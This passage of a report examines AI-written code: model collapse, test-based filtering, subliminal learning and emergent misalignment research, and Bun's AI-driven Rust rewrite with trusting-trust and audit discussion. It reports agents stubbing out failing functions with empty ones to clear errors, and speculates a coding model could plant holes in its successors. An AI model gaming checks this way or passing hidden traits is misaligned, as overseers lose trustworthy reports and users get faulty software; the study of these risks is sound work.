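The first term has an expected value of *σ*². The second has an expected value of *σ*²/*M*, because that is the variance of an average of *M* independent numbers. The expected new variance is therefore *σ*²(1 − 1/*M*), and after *n* generations it is

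*σ*² × (1 − 1/*M*)ⁿ

With *M* = 100, each generation loses 1% of the variance on average. About 90% remains after 10 generations, 37% after 100 and less than 1% after 500.

Dividing by *M* − 1 instead of *M* corrects the bias and keeps the expected variance constant. But Shumailov and colleagues prove that the variance still eventually falls to zero. Each generation multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages 1, but a 10% fall followed by a 10% rise leaves 99% of the original. The variance therefore shrinks in most runs, while a few runs with very large variance keep the average constant. For the same reason, a typical run without the correction keeps about 13% of its variance after 100 generations, compared with an average of 37%.

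Collapse of this kind is slow when the samples are large. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, show that the number of generations it takes grows roughly in proportion to *M*. They also show that a word that occurs *c* times in the original data has at least a 1 − e^(−*c*/*k*) chance of surviving *k* generations. For ten generations, that is at least 63% for a word that occurs ten times and almost 100% for one that occurs a hundred times. Common programming idioms should therefore survive for a long time. However, these results assume that each model fits its training data nearly perfectly, and the OPT models got worse within a few generations.

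### Adding to old data instead of replacing it

In all of these calculations, each generation's output replaces the earlier data. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) calculates what happens if developers keep the old data and add the new output to it. The calculation is for linear regression, in which a model learns a straight-line relationship from noisy data and then uses it to generate a new batch of noisy data.

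Let *c* be the expected squared error of the first model, which learns from real data. With replacement, each generation inherits all the earlier errors and adds one of its own, so the error after *n* generations is *c* × *n*. With accumulation, the newest batch makes up only 1/*i* of the data at generation *i*. Its noise moves the fit by only 1/*i* as much, which adds *c*/*i*² to the squared error. The total is

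*c* × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*²)

However many generations there are, this sum stays below π²/6, or about 1.64.

| Generation | Error if new data replaces old | Error if new data is added |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | *c* | *c* |
| 10 | 10*c* | 1.55*c* |
| 100 | 100*c* | 1.63*c* |

Gerstgrasser and colleagues saw the same contrast in small language models trained on children's stories. Replacing the stories with generated ones made each generation of models worse, while adding generated stories to the originals kept the error steady or reduced it. Accumulation also gives later models more data, so the researchers also tested replacement with a generated dataset that grew at the same rate. The models still got worse, though more slowly, so keeping the original data matters in itself. Accumulation protected image generators less well. Their error rose slowly, and they stopped producing details such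 as glasses on faces.

Public code fits accumulation much better than replacement, because nobody deletes the old repositories when a new model comes out. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) make this argument about the whole internet in *Position*. However, companies train on a selection of the available code, and the human-written share of that code is falling. Schaeffer and colleagues report that error seems to level off in this case too, but that nobody has proved it. Some proofs for accumulation also require that the rate of AI output grow no faster than linearly. Weekly public commits on GitHub more than doubled in the six months to March 2026. If AI output kept doubling at that pace, it would break this condition.

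Part of the dispute is over what "model collapse" means. Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions in 28 papers. Some count any rise in error as collapse, which would include the 64% rise in the regression example. Others require the error to grow without limit, which would exclude it, though a rise of that size could still matter to a company.

Schaeffer and colleagues expect models to lose some rare material, though they can't say how much, and they don't expect catastrophic failure. Coding models have improved greatly while AI's share of public code has risen, so any harm from AI-written training data has so far been smaller than the gains from other sources. Average performance could still hide a loss of rare knowledge, because most coding tests use common languages and tasks.

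### What running the code adds

Code has an advantage over prose as training data because a computer can run it. A developer can have a model write many solutions to a problem, run tests on each and train only on those that pass. Many companies also use tests in reinforcement learning, where a model attempts a task repeatedly and training strengthens whatever led to a passing attempt. Tests can supply information that the models' own output lacks. For example, a test with the correct time in Kathmandu as its expected answer will reject a function that gets it wrong, even if every model makes the same mistake.

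An outside check can prevent collapse, but it also limits what a model learns. In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained an image generator on 500 handwritten digits and then retrained it on its own output 40 times. The digits became clearer when a filter rejected poor images and degraded badly without one. Their mathematical analysis of linear regression shows that the model eventually settles on the filter's standard of correctness. If the filter is biased, the early gains level off and may reverse. The researchers did not test code, but the analogy would be a model that keeps improving at passing tests but not at anything the tests don't cover.

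In *When AI Reviews Its Own Code*, Song, Cai and Zhao (2026) retrained four small code models, each five times on 5,000 samples of its own output. Some runs used no filter. Others used a fixed check, either that Python could compile the code or that the code was long enough and not too repetitive. In the rest, the model scored its own samples and kept the top quarter. The table shows the share of problems each model solved in HumanEval+, a standard set of programming exercises, with the best result for each type of filter.

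| Model | Before | No filter | Fixed check | Self-scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SantaCoder | 17.1% | 7.3% | 7.9% | 10.4% |
| StarCoder2 | 27.4% | 10.4% | 9.2% | 12.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 37.2% | 4.3% | 9.8% | 12.2% |
| Code Llama | 28.7% | 13.4% | 17.1% | 13.4% |

Every model scored far lower at the end than at the start. Song and colleagues conclude that stable training needs outside checks, because a model that reviews its own work can come to approve everything. They saw signs of this when the scores models gave their own work rose while correctness fell. But self-scoring gave the best HumanEval+ result for three of the four models. On another set of exercises, two of the models did better with no filter than with either of the filters that had worked best on HumanEval+.

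The experiment is a poor guide to what happens when companies train on public code, because it replaced the training data in every round and never added human code. None of the runs it compares used fresh human code for the same amount of training, so repeated fine-tuning may have caused some of the decline. The fixed checks were also very weak, since a function that subtracts an hour where it should add one still compiles.

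### How well tests filter generated code

Real tests work better, though the results are less simple than one might expect. Gureja, Tommasone and colleagues (*Verification Limits Code LLM Training*, 2025) had DeepSeek-V3 write programming problems, solutions and tests, then fine-tuned a smaller Cohere model on the results. For 41,000 problems, they had both a solution that passed its tests and one that failed. Training on the passing solutions led to scores on standard exercises 3 percentage points higher than training on the failing ones. In a separate comparison, training on generated solutions came within 1 point of training on human solutions to the same problems.

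Stricter filtering did not always help. Requiring solutions to pass two tests gave better results than requiring one, but requiring three or four made the results worse, because it removed more of the hard problems. Accepting solutions that passed 60–80% of their tests generally worked better than accepting only those that passed every test.

The loss of hard problems also explains why, in *OpenCodeReasoning* (2025), a model trained on solutions that failed every test did better than one trained on the same number that passed. The failed solutions came from harder problems. In *OpenCodeInstruct* (2025), passing solutions clearly beat failing ones but were only slightly better than a random selection. Correct code is better training data than incorrect code for the same problem, but filtering out incorrect code can make the training data worse overall if only easy problems remain.

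Generated tests are also unreliable. When human programmers reviewed the tests for 300 Python samples, Gureja and colleagues found that only 21% were correct and complete, while another 54% were correct but missed some cases. Of the solutions that failed the generated tests, 49% passed tests written by junior experts, so the filter was discarding a lot of good code.

*UCoder* (2025) describes another method, which needs no prepared tests. It samples 128 solutions to each problem, runs them and selects those whose results agree. The selected code ran successfully more often than the rest and was about as varied. This method can't catch a mistake that most of the solutions share, such as the faulty circle calculation that agents repeated in the missile experiment.

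These studies show that generated code can be useful training data. Most involve one round of training, often of a weaker model on a stronger one's output, so they don't show what would happen over many generations. Generated problems can be useful too. In *FrontierSmith* (2026), a model trained on 200 generated open-ended problems scored 8.6 on a benchmark when the problems were unfiltered and 10.6 when they were filtered. A model trained on 200 conventional problems scored 5.4.

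Tests miss much of what makes a program good. Gureja and colleagues acknowledge that they measured only whether code worked, not whether it was readable, efficient or easy to maintain. A new time-zone function could pass every test and still duplicate one already in the project. It could also open any file a stranger names, if no test covers that. Insecure code that recurs across projects would mostly pass a filter based on tests, because it does what its users want.

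Companies can't test most public code this way, because many repositories have few tests and others depend on packages that no longer install. But the AI code in an established project has usually passed some tests and a person's review before merging, so its quality as training data is probably between that of the unfiltered and the tested samples in these experiments.

### Familiar libraries and languages

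Training on model output could also make it harder for new libraries and languages to catch on. *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (2025) recorded which libraries and languages commercial and open models used for coding tasks. The models consistently chose well-established libraries over newer ones that were gaining users quickly. They strongly preferred Python, even for tasks where another language would arguably have been better.

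A simple calculation shows how this preference could reinforce itself. Suppose 40% of programmers would choose a new library for some job, and that a model chooses it 80% as often as it appears in the model's training data. Let *a* be the share of new code that AI writes. If each model trains on the code of the previous period, the library's share settles at

(1 − *a*) × 0.4 / (1 − 0.8 × *a*)

The share falls from 40% with no AI code to 33% when AI writes half the code and 14% when AI writes 90%. The model's bias is the same in each case, but less human code remains to correct it. The real effect would be weaker if models kept training on older human code, although that code might not contain the new library.

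This route needs the least unusual training of the three by which AI code might subtly affect later models. The researchers observed the preference in models that people already use, without special fine-tuning. But they did not train new models on the output, so the feedback is still a hypothesis. Their tasks also differ from most work in existing repositories, where an agent can see which language and libraries the project uses. A developer who wants a newer library can name it in the instruction or the agent configuration file. The risk is greatest in new projects whose owners let the agent choose, though even there an old, well-tested library may be the right choice.

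### Traits hidden in harmless data

A model may also pass on a trait to a model trained on its output, even when that output is unrelated to the trait. Cloud and colleagues reported this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues repeated and extended their work in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026). In a typical experiment, the researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats and ask it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything but numbers. They then fine-tune a "student", a copy of the same model without the instruction, on 10,000 of the remaining answers. The student names cats more often than before when asked for its favourite animal.

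If a new model picked up an unwanted trait from public code that another model wrote, no inspection of the code would reveal the problem, and a filter that checked for bugs would pass every file.

Nief and colleagues found the effect fragile. It appeared when they used LoRA, a method that reduces computation by leaving the original model unchanged and training a small addition to it. The effect was strongest for medium-sized additions and disappeared when they trained the whole model. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation. In one test, a model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training. After training, it did so in 50.4% of answers with the same system prompt as in training, but in only 12.9% with no system prompt.

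Scraped repositories differ greatly from these conditions. They mix code from many models and millions of people, with no shared system prompt, and companies usually train all of a new model's weights on them. A company that used LoRA to fine-tune a model on a large batch of code from another copy of it would come closer to these conditions. Nief and colleagues studied small open models. They can't say whether their explanation covers the strong effects that Cloud and colleagues found in OpenAI's models because, they note, OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

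### Insecure code and bad behaviour

Training a model on insecure code can also affect how it answers general questions. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned several models on examples in which an assistant supplied code with security flaws. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the models then wrote insecure code and gave toxic and otherwise harmful answers to general questions. The effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and the largest Qwen coding model.

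Fine-tuning on code was not enough to cause this change, since models trained on secure code did not show it. The flaws alone don't account for it either, because models trained on insecure code that was presented as educational did not change in this way. A plausible explanation is that the training examples showed an assistant behaving badly, by slipping flaws into its answers without being asked, and the model learned to behave badly in general.

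Public code differs from the flawed examples that Betley and colleagues trained on. Most of the labelled AI files that Schreiber and Tippe scanned had no recognised weakness, and a file in a repository isn't an answer to a user who trusted an assistant. Human programmers have also published insecure code for decades, and models have trained on it without obvious effects of this kind.

Training on records of agents' work is a more realistic danger. A company might fine-tune its next model on thousands of sessions in which an agent carried out a user's instructions, keeping only those where the tests passed. If the agent often left security holes that no test covered, the new model would learn from an assistant that supplies insecure code to people who didn't ask for it. The proportion of flawed examples would still be much lower than in the experiment, and it isn't clear how low it must be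 to be harmless. Scanning the sessions for known weaknesses before training would be an easy precaution.

### Keeping human code identifiable

The experiments on collapse suggest that developers should first of all keep the human data they have. An archive of public code from before June 2021, when GitHub previewed Copilot, contains almost no AI output. Shumailov and colleagues argue that companies that collected data early have an advantage, and Schaeffer and colleagues say the leading companies already have such collections. The archive need not make up most of the training data, since keeping 10% of the original text prevented most of the damage in the Wikipedia experiment.

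But old code goes out of date. An archive from 2021 contains no examples of libraries that appeared later, and it includes flaws that programmers have since fixed. A model therefore needs recent code too, and its developers may want to leave out some AI-written code or give it less weight. *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse* (2025) reports success with this approach on prose, using a detector to identify machine-written text. For code, model developers could use a detector or rely on trailers and other labels.

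Suppose a company collects 1,000 recent functions, 400 of them written by AI, and removes those it identifies as AI-written. The table compares three ways to identify them. The weak detector has the error rates that Wang and colleagues measured in their study of insecure code, and the good detector has the invented rates used earlier (*t* = 0.90, *f* = 0.08).

| Method | AI functions kept | Human functions kept | AI share of what remains |
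|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 400 | 600 | 40% |
| Labels on a tenth of AI code | 360 | 600 | 38% |
| Weak detector | 112 | 426 | 21% |
| Good detector | 40 | 552 | 7% |

Filtering by sparse labels removes very little AI code. Filtering with a weak detector removes more, but it also discards 174 human functions, probably not at random. The benchmark by Orel and colleagues showed that detectors tend to misclassify unfamiliar human code, so a filter that relies on a detector would tend to discard unusual human work, which is the material most at risk from model collapse.

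Labels that name the model would allow more selective filtering. A company could exclude its own models' output, which is the most likely to pass hidden traits to its next model, or code written by a model with a known security fault. The Linux kernel's original trailer would have made this possible.

Poor labelling also makes the effect of training on AI code harder to measure. To find out whether AI code makes models worse, researchers would train one model on recent human code and another on recent AI code of the same kind, then compare them. If 30% of the supposedly human code came from AI, and the effect were proportional to the share of AI code, the experiment would show only 70% of the true difference.

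## Bun, a project that passed from human to machine authorship

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript, the main programming language of the web, outside a browser. It also installs packages, runs tests and prepares code for release. Jarred Sumner started it in 2021 and wrote the first version himself, before language models could do that work. By August 2025 a bot was at times authoring more than half of the project's commits, and its share later peaked above 80%, according to RedMonk's *What Bun Can Tell Us About AI, Open Source and Anthropic* (2026). Sumner said in May 2026 that his team had not typed code for many months.

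Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025 to speed up work on Claude Code, its coding agent, which already depended on Bun. According to Bun's announcement, Claude Code reaches users as a Bun executable, a ready-to-run file with Bun inside it, and "If Bun breaks, Claude Code breaks." By then a Claude Code bot had more merged pull requests in Bun's repository than any other account, so an AI system was maintaining software it depended on.

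As the bot's share rose, the number of human contributors fell by roughly half. RedMonk could identify about seven employees from before the sale. At least four of them have left or stopped contributing, and another went from 745 commits to one. RedMonk warns that their reasons may be unrelated to AI. Bun is also far from typical, since RedMonk later scanned 15 critical projects and found very little declared AI help.

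An auditor would want to know whether Bun behaves correctly, whether anyone understands it, and whether anyone can trace where its code came from. A good answer to one doesn't guarantee good answers to the others. A program can pass every test even if nobody can explain it, and a team that fully understands the source code may not know whether the program on users' computers was built from it.

### A million lines in eleven days

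In May 2026 Sumner had Claude translate Bun from the programming language Zig into Rust. Zig requires programmers to specify when to release each piece of memory. If they forget, the program slowly uses up the computer's memory, and if they release memory too early, the program may crash or give an attacker a way in. Bun was prone to both mistakes because it mixes manually managed memory with memory that JavaScript manages automatically. Rust releases memory automatically, and its compiler (which translates source code into a program the computer can run) rejects code that might use memory after releasing it.

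Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year to translate it by hand, and says the team would never have done so.

Sumner used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 for much of the work. He began by talking to Claude for about three hours about how to express common Zig patterns in Rust, and Claude turned the conversation into a guide for other agents. A group of agents then worked out how long each stored value had to stay in memory. After a trial on three files, Sumner had as many as 64 copies of Claude work on all 1,448. For each file, one agent wrote the translation, two looked for faults and another applied the corrections. The reviewing agents saw the new code but not the reasoning behind it, and were told to assume the code was wrong.

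At first none of the new code worked. The compiler reported about 16,000 errors, and some agents replaced the faulty functions with empty ones until Sumner changed their instructions. The agents then worked through the failing tests. On 14 May, 11 days after the start, every test passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor that Bun supports, and Sumner merged the result. The merge added just over a million lines, and the work would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices.

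The merge raised the machine-written share of Bun's code almost overnight. Until then, the code had included years of human work. Afterwards, most of the remaining human-written code was in the part that was already in C++, about a fifth of Bun, and in the outside libraries Bun includes. But the agents had instructions to keep the old structure, so the design of the Rust version is still largely human.

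### Whether it behaves correctly

The best evidence that the translation works is Bun's test suite. On Linux it has 60,624 tests, which make about 1.4 million checks. The tests are written in TypeScript, a variant of JavaScript, so the same tests could run against both the Zig and Rust versions. Sumner reports that the team did not skip or delete any.

However, michaellady's *Lessons learned* (2026), one user's AI-assisted study of the merge, reports that the team changed some tests. Some of these check that Bun rejects deeply nested data. Sumner explains that the Rust version uses less memory for each level of nesting, so it could read data that the old one could not. That is a good reason to change a test, but it means the standard for judging the translation changed slightly while the work was under way.

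By July, Sumner knew of 19 things that had worked in the Zig version and broken in the Rust one, all since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. Zig's "assert" always runs the code inside it, while Rust's "debug_assert!" runs that code in developers' test builds but removes it from the released program. One "debug_assert!" contained the code that registered a file for automatic reloading, so reloading worked for Bun's developers but sometimes failed for users.

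Another fault came from a number that an agent had put in as a placeholder. The Zig code set aside space for long file names in blocks of 2,048, but the translation used blocks of 64. This cut the number of names Bun could hold from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and some projects needed more.

Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, argues in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026) that because the tests missed so many bugs in the Zig version, there is no reason to expect them to catch everything in a million unreviewed lines of new code. The 19 faults show that the tests did miss things. But Rust's compiler also checked the translation, and it rejects the kind of memory mistakes that caused many of the old bugs, whether or not a test would have found them.

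The compiler gives no such guarantee for code inside blocks marked "unsafe", where the programmer is responsible for memory safety. Bun's *Rust codebase audit* (2026) counted 13,365 of these blocks a week after the merge and estimated that safe code could replace about 9,300 of them. It also listed functions that were labelled safe but were not. AI produced this audit of AI-written code, so its judgements are best treated as leads to check, although anyone can repeat the count. In July, about 27,000 of the 780,000 lines of Rust were still in unsafe blocks.

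Other AI checks found serious faults but missed some. During the translation, agents examined the compiled program and confirmed 23 places where the compiler had produced wrong instructions because the Rust code broke one of the language's rules about shared memory. michaellady reports that the fixes covered 22 of them and the last was still there two days after the merge. Soon afterwards, a pull request that repaired 36 security flaws had to drop three automatic fixes. One would have made the program use memory it had already released, and another did not fix the flaw it targeted.

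Claude Code switched to the Rust version on 17 June, two months before the first stable release, which *Bun 1.4* (Jarred, Ciro and colleagues, 2026) announced on 20 August. Willison (2026) independently confirmed the switch by finding the names of 563 Rust source files inside an installed copy of Claude Code. Sumner reports that Claude Code started 10% faster on Linux after the switch and that otherwise "barely anyone noticed". Prisma, a database company, had found that the old version's pool of database connections stopped working after a computer paused and resumed. One of its engineers told Sumner that the Rust version handled this perfectly.

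Months of use by so many people are good evidence of how Bun handles ordinary tasks, but much weaker evidence of how it handles the unusual inputs an attacker would choose.

### Whether anyone understands it

Sumner says he read a lot of the new code beside the old and checked that the reviewing agents were catching differences between them, but he doesn't say how much he read. If he had read every line in the eleven days, he would have had less than a second for each, even without sleeping, so he must have relied mainly on samples, tests and the reviewing agents. According to michaellady, no person other than Sumner formally approved the pull request.

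Sumner argues that anyone who understands the Zig code also understands the Rust, because the agents translated it so closely. This is a fair point about Bun's overall design but less convincing about details, since most of the 19 faults arose where the two languages look alike but behave differently. In those places, knowing the Zig code could make a reader more confident in a misreading of the Rust. The argument also applies only to people who knew the Zig code, and several of them no longer contribute.

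Programmers call the gap between the code a team has and the code its members understand "comprehension debt". It is a debt because the team puts off the work of understanding the code. Suppose an agent writes the time-zone library's conversion function, and the team merges it because the tests pass. When a country changes its time-zone rules two years later, someone has to work out how the function handles old dates before changing it. The related term "cognitive debt" can also mean the loss of a person's skill or memory through relying on AI.

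Experiments support the idea that using AI can reduce understanding. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026), in which developers used an unfamiliar programming library with or without AI. Those with AI understood the library less well, were worse at reading and debugging code, and were not significantly faster on average. In a 2025 study by Kosmyna and colleagues, people who wrote essays with a language model remembered less of what they wrote and felt less ownership of it. Both studies concern people learning or writing something new, and neither measured what an experienced team knows about its own program after a year of working through agents.

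The evidence for that is mostly anecdotal. Bodkin and colleagues quote an Anthropic employee who described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". RedMonk asks whether Bun's team is building up such a debt, and concludes that a year of AI contributions is too short a period to tell. The cause is well supported, but nobody has measured how large the debt is or how much harm it does.

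Maintainers often don't understand human-written code either. Its authors have left or forgotten why they made their choices, and its documentation is out of date. Kelley, who does not admire the rewrite, describes Bun's earlier code as "Hacks on top of hacks". AI-written code should be compared with code like this rather than with an ideal program whose authors remember everything.

AI may also make the debt easier to reduce. An agent can read a large program, explain a function in a minute and write the missing documentation, and it remains available after a human author has changed jobs. This argument is strong for questions about what the code does, because a programmer can test the agent's answers by running the code. It is weaker for questions about why the code does it. If nobody made a deliberate choice or recorded the reason, the agent can only guess, and its guess may sound as convincing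 as a real explanation.

Somebody also has to know what to ask an agent. In the file-name code, a comment beside the limit of 64 described it as a stand-in until a later phase of the work. Any agent could have explained that correctly, but it seems nobody asked before users reached the limit.

### Whether anyone can trace its origin

Bun's origin is better documented than that of most AI-written code, because Sumner has named the model, described the method and published the dates. The permanent record in the repository is much less complete. The translation took about 6,500 commits, and michaellady reports that a squash merge reduced them to one. michaellady also found that the team had deleted the translation guide, the table of memory decisions and the lists of known faults from the repository just before the merge. michaellady recovered and published several of these files.

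The translation also broke the link between each line and its history. Git traces a line of the translated code to a single commit from May 2026, unless someone has changed the line since. The older history still records who worked on the original and any reasons they gave, but a programmer has to find the matching Zig file first.

Even a complete history of the source code would not fully account for what users run, because a compiler turns that code into the executable. In 1984 Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, showed that a compiler could insert malicious code that does not appear in the program's source. His lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust* explains the attack in stages.

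Thompson starts with a program that prints an exact copy of its own source code. Such a program can reproduce any other code along with its own, including hidden code.

Next he shows that a compiler can contain information that its source code doesn't. Programmers usually write a C compiler in C and use the existing version to compile the next. Suppose they want the compiler to translate the symbol "\v" into character number 11. The first time, they have to put the number 11 in the source code. Once they have compiled that version, they can replace the number with "\v", because the compiled version already translates it into 11. Every later version still contains the 11, though the number no longer appears in the source.

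Thompson then uses this to attack the Unix login program. He adds code that makes the compiler recognise the program and insert a back door, so that it also accepts a password known to the attacker. The login program's source code shows no sign of the back door, but anyone who reads the compiler's source will find the code that inserts it.

To hide it, he adds a second piece of code, which recognises the compiler's own source and inserts both pieces. He compiles this version once, then deletes both pieces from the source. The source is now clean, but the infected compiler puts the hidden code back each time it compiles that source. Thompson concluded that no amount of checking source code protects people from untrusted code like this.

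Bun and Claude Code form a similar loop, because Claude Code runs on Bun and helps to write its next version. A tampered copy of Bun could in principle alter what Claude Code reads or writes, and so insert changes into that next version. Nobody has reported such an attack, and the changes would normally have to pass through Bun's public source code, where people could find them. The model behind Claude Code is a closer match for Thompson's compiler, because it helps to build its successors and nobody can read its weights as they would read source code. If it tended to leave a certain kind of hole in programs, people could not find that hole in any source code until the model had written it into a program.

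### Wheeler's second compiler

David Wheeler found a way to detect Thompson's attack, which he set out most fully in his 2009 dissertation *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*. The method needs a second compiler. Call the suspect compiler *A* and its published source code *S*. The auditor first uses *A* to compile *S* and confirms that the result is an exact copy of *A*. The check then has three steps:

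1. Compile *S* with an unrelated compiler, *T*. The result, *X*, will not be identical to *A*, because *T* translates code in its own way. But *X* should behave as *S* describes.
2. Compile *S* again, this time with *X*. Call the result *Y*.
3. Compare *Y* with *A*, byte by byte.

If *A* contains no hidden code, *A* and *X* are two translations of the same source code. They should give the same output for the same input, so *Y* should be identical to *A*. If *A* contains Thompson's hidden code, *X* does not, because a clean compiler built it from clean source. *Y* will then also be clean, so it will differ from *A*.

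*T* can be slow, old or full of bugs, as long as it compiles *S* correctly and does not contain the same hidden code. Wheeler used Intel's compiler to check GCC, a widely used free compiler. The compiler under test must also produce identical output every time it compiles the same source. A match shows only that the executable corresponds to its source code, so someone still has to read the source to judge its quality.

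### When related models write and review

The Bun rewrite had no equivalent of the second compiler that Wheeler used as an independent check. Claude wrote the code, reviewed it and later looked for security flaws. The tests used to check the translation were not fully independent either, because Claude probably wrote some of them. According to Bun's announcement, the Claude Code bot was already submitting fixes with tests before the sale.

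Keeping the reviewing agents apart from the writer was still useful. A reviewer who hasn't seen the writer's reasoning is less likely to be persuaded by it, and Sumner gives examples of serious memory faults that the reviewing agents caught. But separate sessions of one model have the same training, so they may miss the same faults. Suppose each of two reviewing agents misses 20% of faults. If their mistakes were independent, together they would miss 4%. With a correlation of 0.6, about what the missile-program experiment implied for programs in different languages, they would miss nearly 14%.

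A model from another company would be a better second reviewer, especially against sabotage. An attacker who had tampered with one company's model would probably not have tampered with another's in the same way, so the second model comes fairly close to Wheeler's *T* there. It gives less protection against accidental errors, because models from different companies are trained on much of the same material and often fail on the same inputs.

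Conventional tools are more independent. The Rust compiler is not a language model, so there is no reason to expect it to overlook the same faults as Claude. Another independent check is to compare the program with a second one that does the same job. Bun's developers could have fed millions of inputs to both the Zig and Rust versions and compared the results. This would have exposed differences between the versions, though not faults they shared. michaellady found that the agents' instructions instead used the existing tests as the standard.

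Bun also uses tests from Node.js, the older program it aims to replace. Bun 1.4 passes 3,743 of Node's test files. Node's developers wrote these tests for their own program, so the tests are less likely to reflect the assumptions of Bun's team or its agents.

None of these checks can be as conclusive as Wheeler's, which compares two files that should be identical byte for byte. Two programs written by different people or models will never match exactly, so an auditor can only compare their behavior on the inputs that somebody tries.

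### Reproducible builds and machine-checked proofs

A build is reproducible if the same source code and tools always produce exactly the same executable. Several people can build the program separately and compare their copies with the official one. If the copies match, nobody tampered with the program between the source code and the download, unless the tools they all used were infected. Wheeler's method checks for infected tools.

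The Rust file names that Willison found inside Claude Code prove that the program contains Rust code from Bun, but they don't show which version it is or whether Anthropic had changed it. With a reproducible build and the right commit, anyone could check the Bun part exactly. They couldn't check the rest, because Claude Code's source code is not open. A reproducible build would work just as well for a program that nobody understood.

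Machine-checked proofs can establish what a program does. Someone first writes a specification, which states precisely, in a formal language, what the program must do. A person or an AI then writes a proof that the program meets the specification, and a small, well-studied checker verifies every step. A wrong proof will fail the check no matter who wrote it. This removes most of the difficulty with related models. Claude could write both the program and its proof, and an auditor would have to trust only the checker and the specification.

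The auditor's main job is then to decide whether the specification requires the right behavior. For the time-zone library, it might require that converting a time to another zone and back always gives the original time. A function that never changes the time would satisfy that requirement, so the proof would be valid even though the library was useless. If an AI also writes the specification, a person has to check it for this kind of mistake.

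Specifications can also be long. In *seL4* (2009), Klein and colleagues describe a proof that a small operating-system kernel, with about 8,700 lines of C, meets its specification. The proof took about 200,000 lines, and the most abstract version of the specification took about 4,900. AI could greatly reduce the work of writing such proofs, as the project that put a quantum computing theorem into checkable form suggests, but it would do much less to reduce the work of reading specifications. The proof also assumed that the hardware worked correctly, and it did not cover properties that the specification leaves out.

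Nobody has a complete formal specification of Bun, which is largely meant to match the behavior of Node.js. michaellady found no proof tools among its dependencies. Formal proof would be more useful for small, critical parts of Bun, such as those that read untrusted data. Rust's compiler already offers something like a limited proof, because it rules out certain kinds of memory misuse in code with no unsafe blocks. An auditor looking for those errors can start with the 27,000 lines in unsafe blocks and the code that passes values to them, and leave most of the other 750,000 lines for later.

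### Testing the people

Neither a proof nor a reproducible build shows whether the people responsible for a program understand it. In an October 2026 paper on companies that develop the most advanced AI models, Bodkin and colleagues propose testing this directly with "comprehension audits". The method would also suit a project like the Bun rewrite.

An audit covers one "contribution", such as an experiment, a change to how a company trains its models or a major piece of software, which may include hundreds of commits. The people who directed the work and accepted the results have to answer for all of it, however much of it AI did. After studying the code and its history, the auditors call these people to a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes, with too little notice for them to learn the material beforehand.

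The meeting resembles a doctoral oral examination. The auditors ask how the contribution works, why its makers designed it that way, what it depends on and how it fails. The makers may use AI to find and display their work but not to produce answers. At least one of them must thoroughly understand each important part of the design, the code and the process behind it, and know the results well. They don't have to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, since nobody in the field knows.

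For Bun, an auditor might ask why a block holds 64 file names, or which statements disappear from the released program. Sumner would probably do well on questions about the overall design, most of which he knew before the translation. He would find it harder to answer questions about where Rust and Zig differ, and about parts maintained by colleagues who have since left. Bodkin and colleagues suggest that when an expert leaves an important system, the others should have about two months to regain the lost understanding if they want to keep changing it.

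A team can pass, pass on condition that it fills certain gaps, or fail. If it fails, the company must pause the release of anything that depends on the contribution until the team fixes the problem. After repeated failures, the department would lose its authority to release software and have to withdraw affected versions. Individuals would face no penalty, and a team could appeal.

The paper doesn't fix how often audits should take place, but it calculates how many a company would need. If a share *q* of its contributions would fail, and the auditors choose *n* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one failure is

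1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

| Share that would fail | Audits for a 50% chance | Audits for a 90% chance | Audits for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

Bodkin and colleagues call 17 audits per quarter a modest budget. That many audits would almost certainly find a failure at a company where 25% of the work would fail, but would have only a 58% chance of finding one if 5% would fail. These figures assume that auditors recognise every failure they meet. If they recognised only half, the company in the last row would need 35 audits instead of 17 for the same 99% chance. Auditors can improve the odds by choosing some work that shows warning signs, such as very little human review, and some at random.

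No company has tried the method, and Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that their grading rules need testing. Auditors would need to be experts with months of access to a company's private work, and few such people exist. If the company pays them or can end their access, they have a reason to be lenient. A company competing closely with rivals may also weaken the rules when an audit could delay a release. To address both problems, Bodkin and colleagues propose that governments require the audits and that companies not be allowed to choose their own auditors.

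A pass would not show that the code was correct, since people can understand a program well and still miss a fault in it. The method would also be hard to apply to ordinary open-source projects, most of which couldn't pay an expert to spend weeks studying one change. Bun is in a better position because Anthropic owns it. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, but neither promise includes testing what the staff understand.
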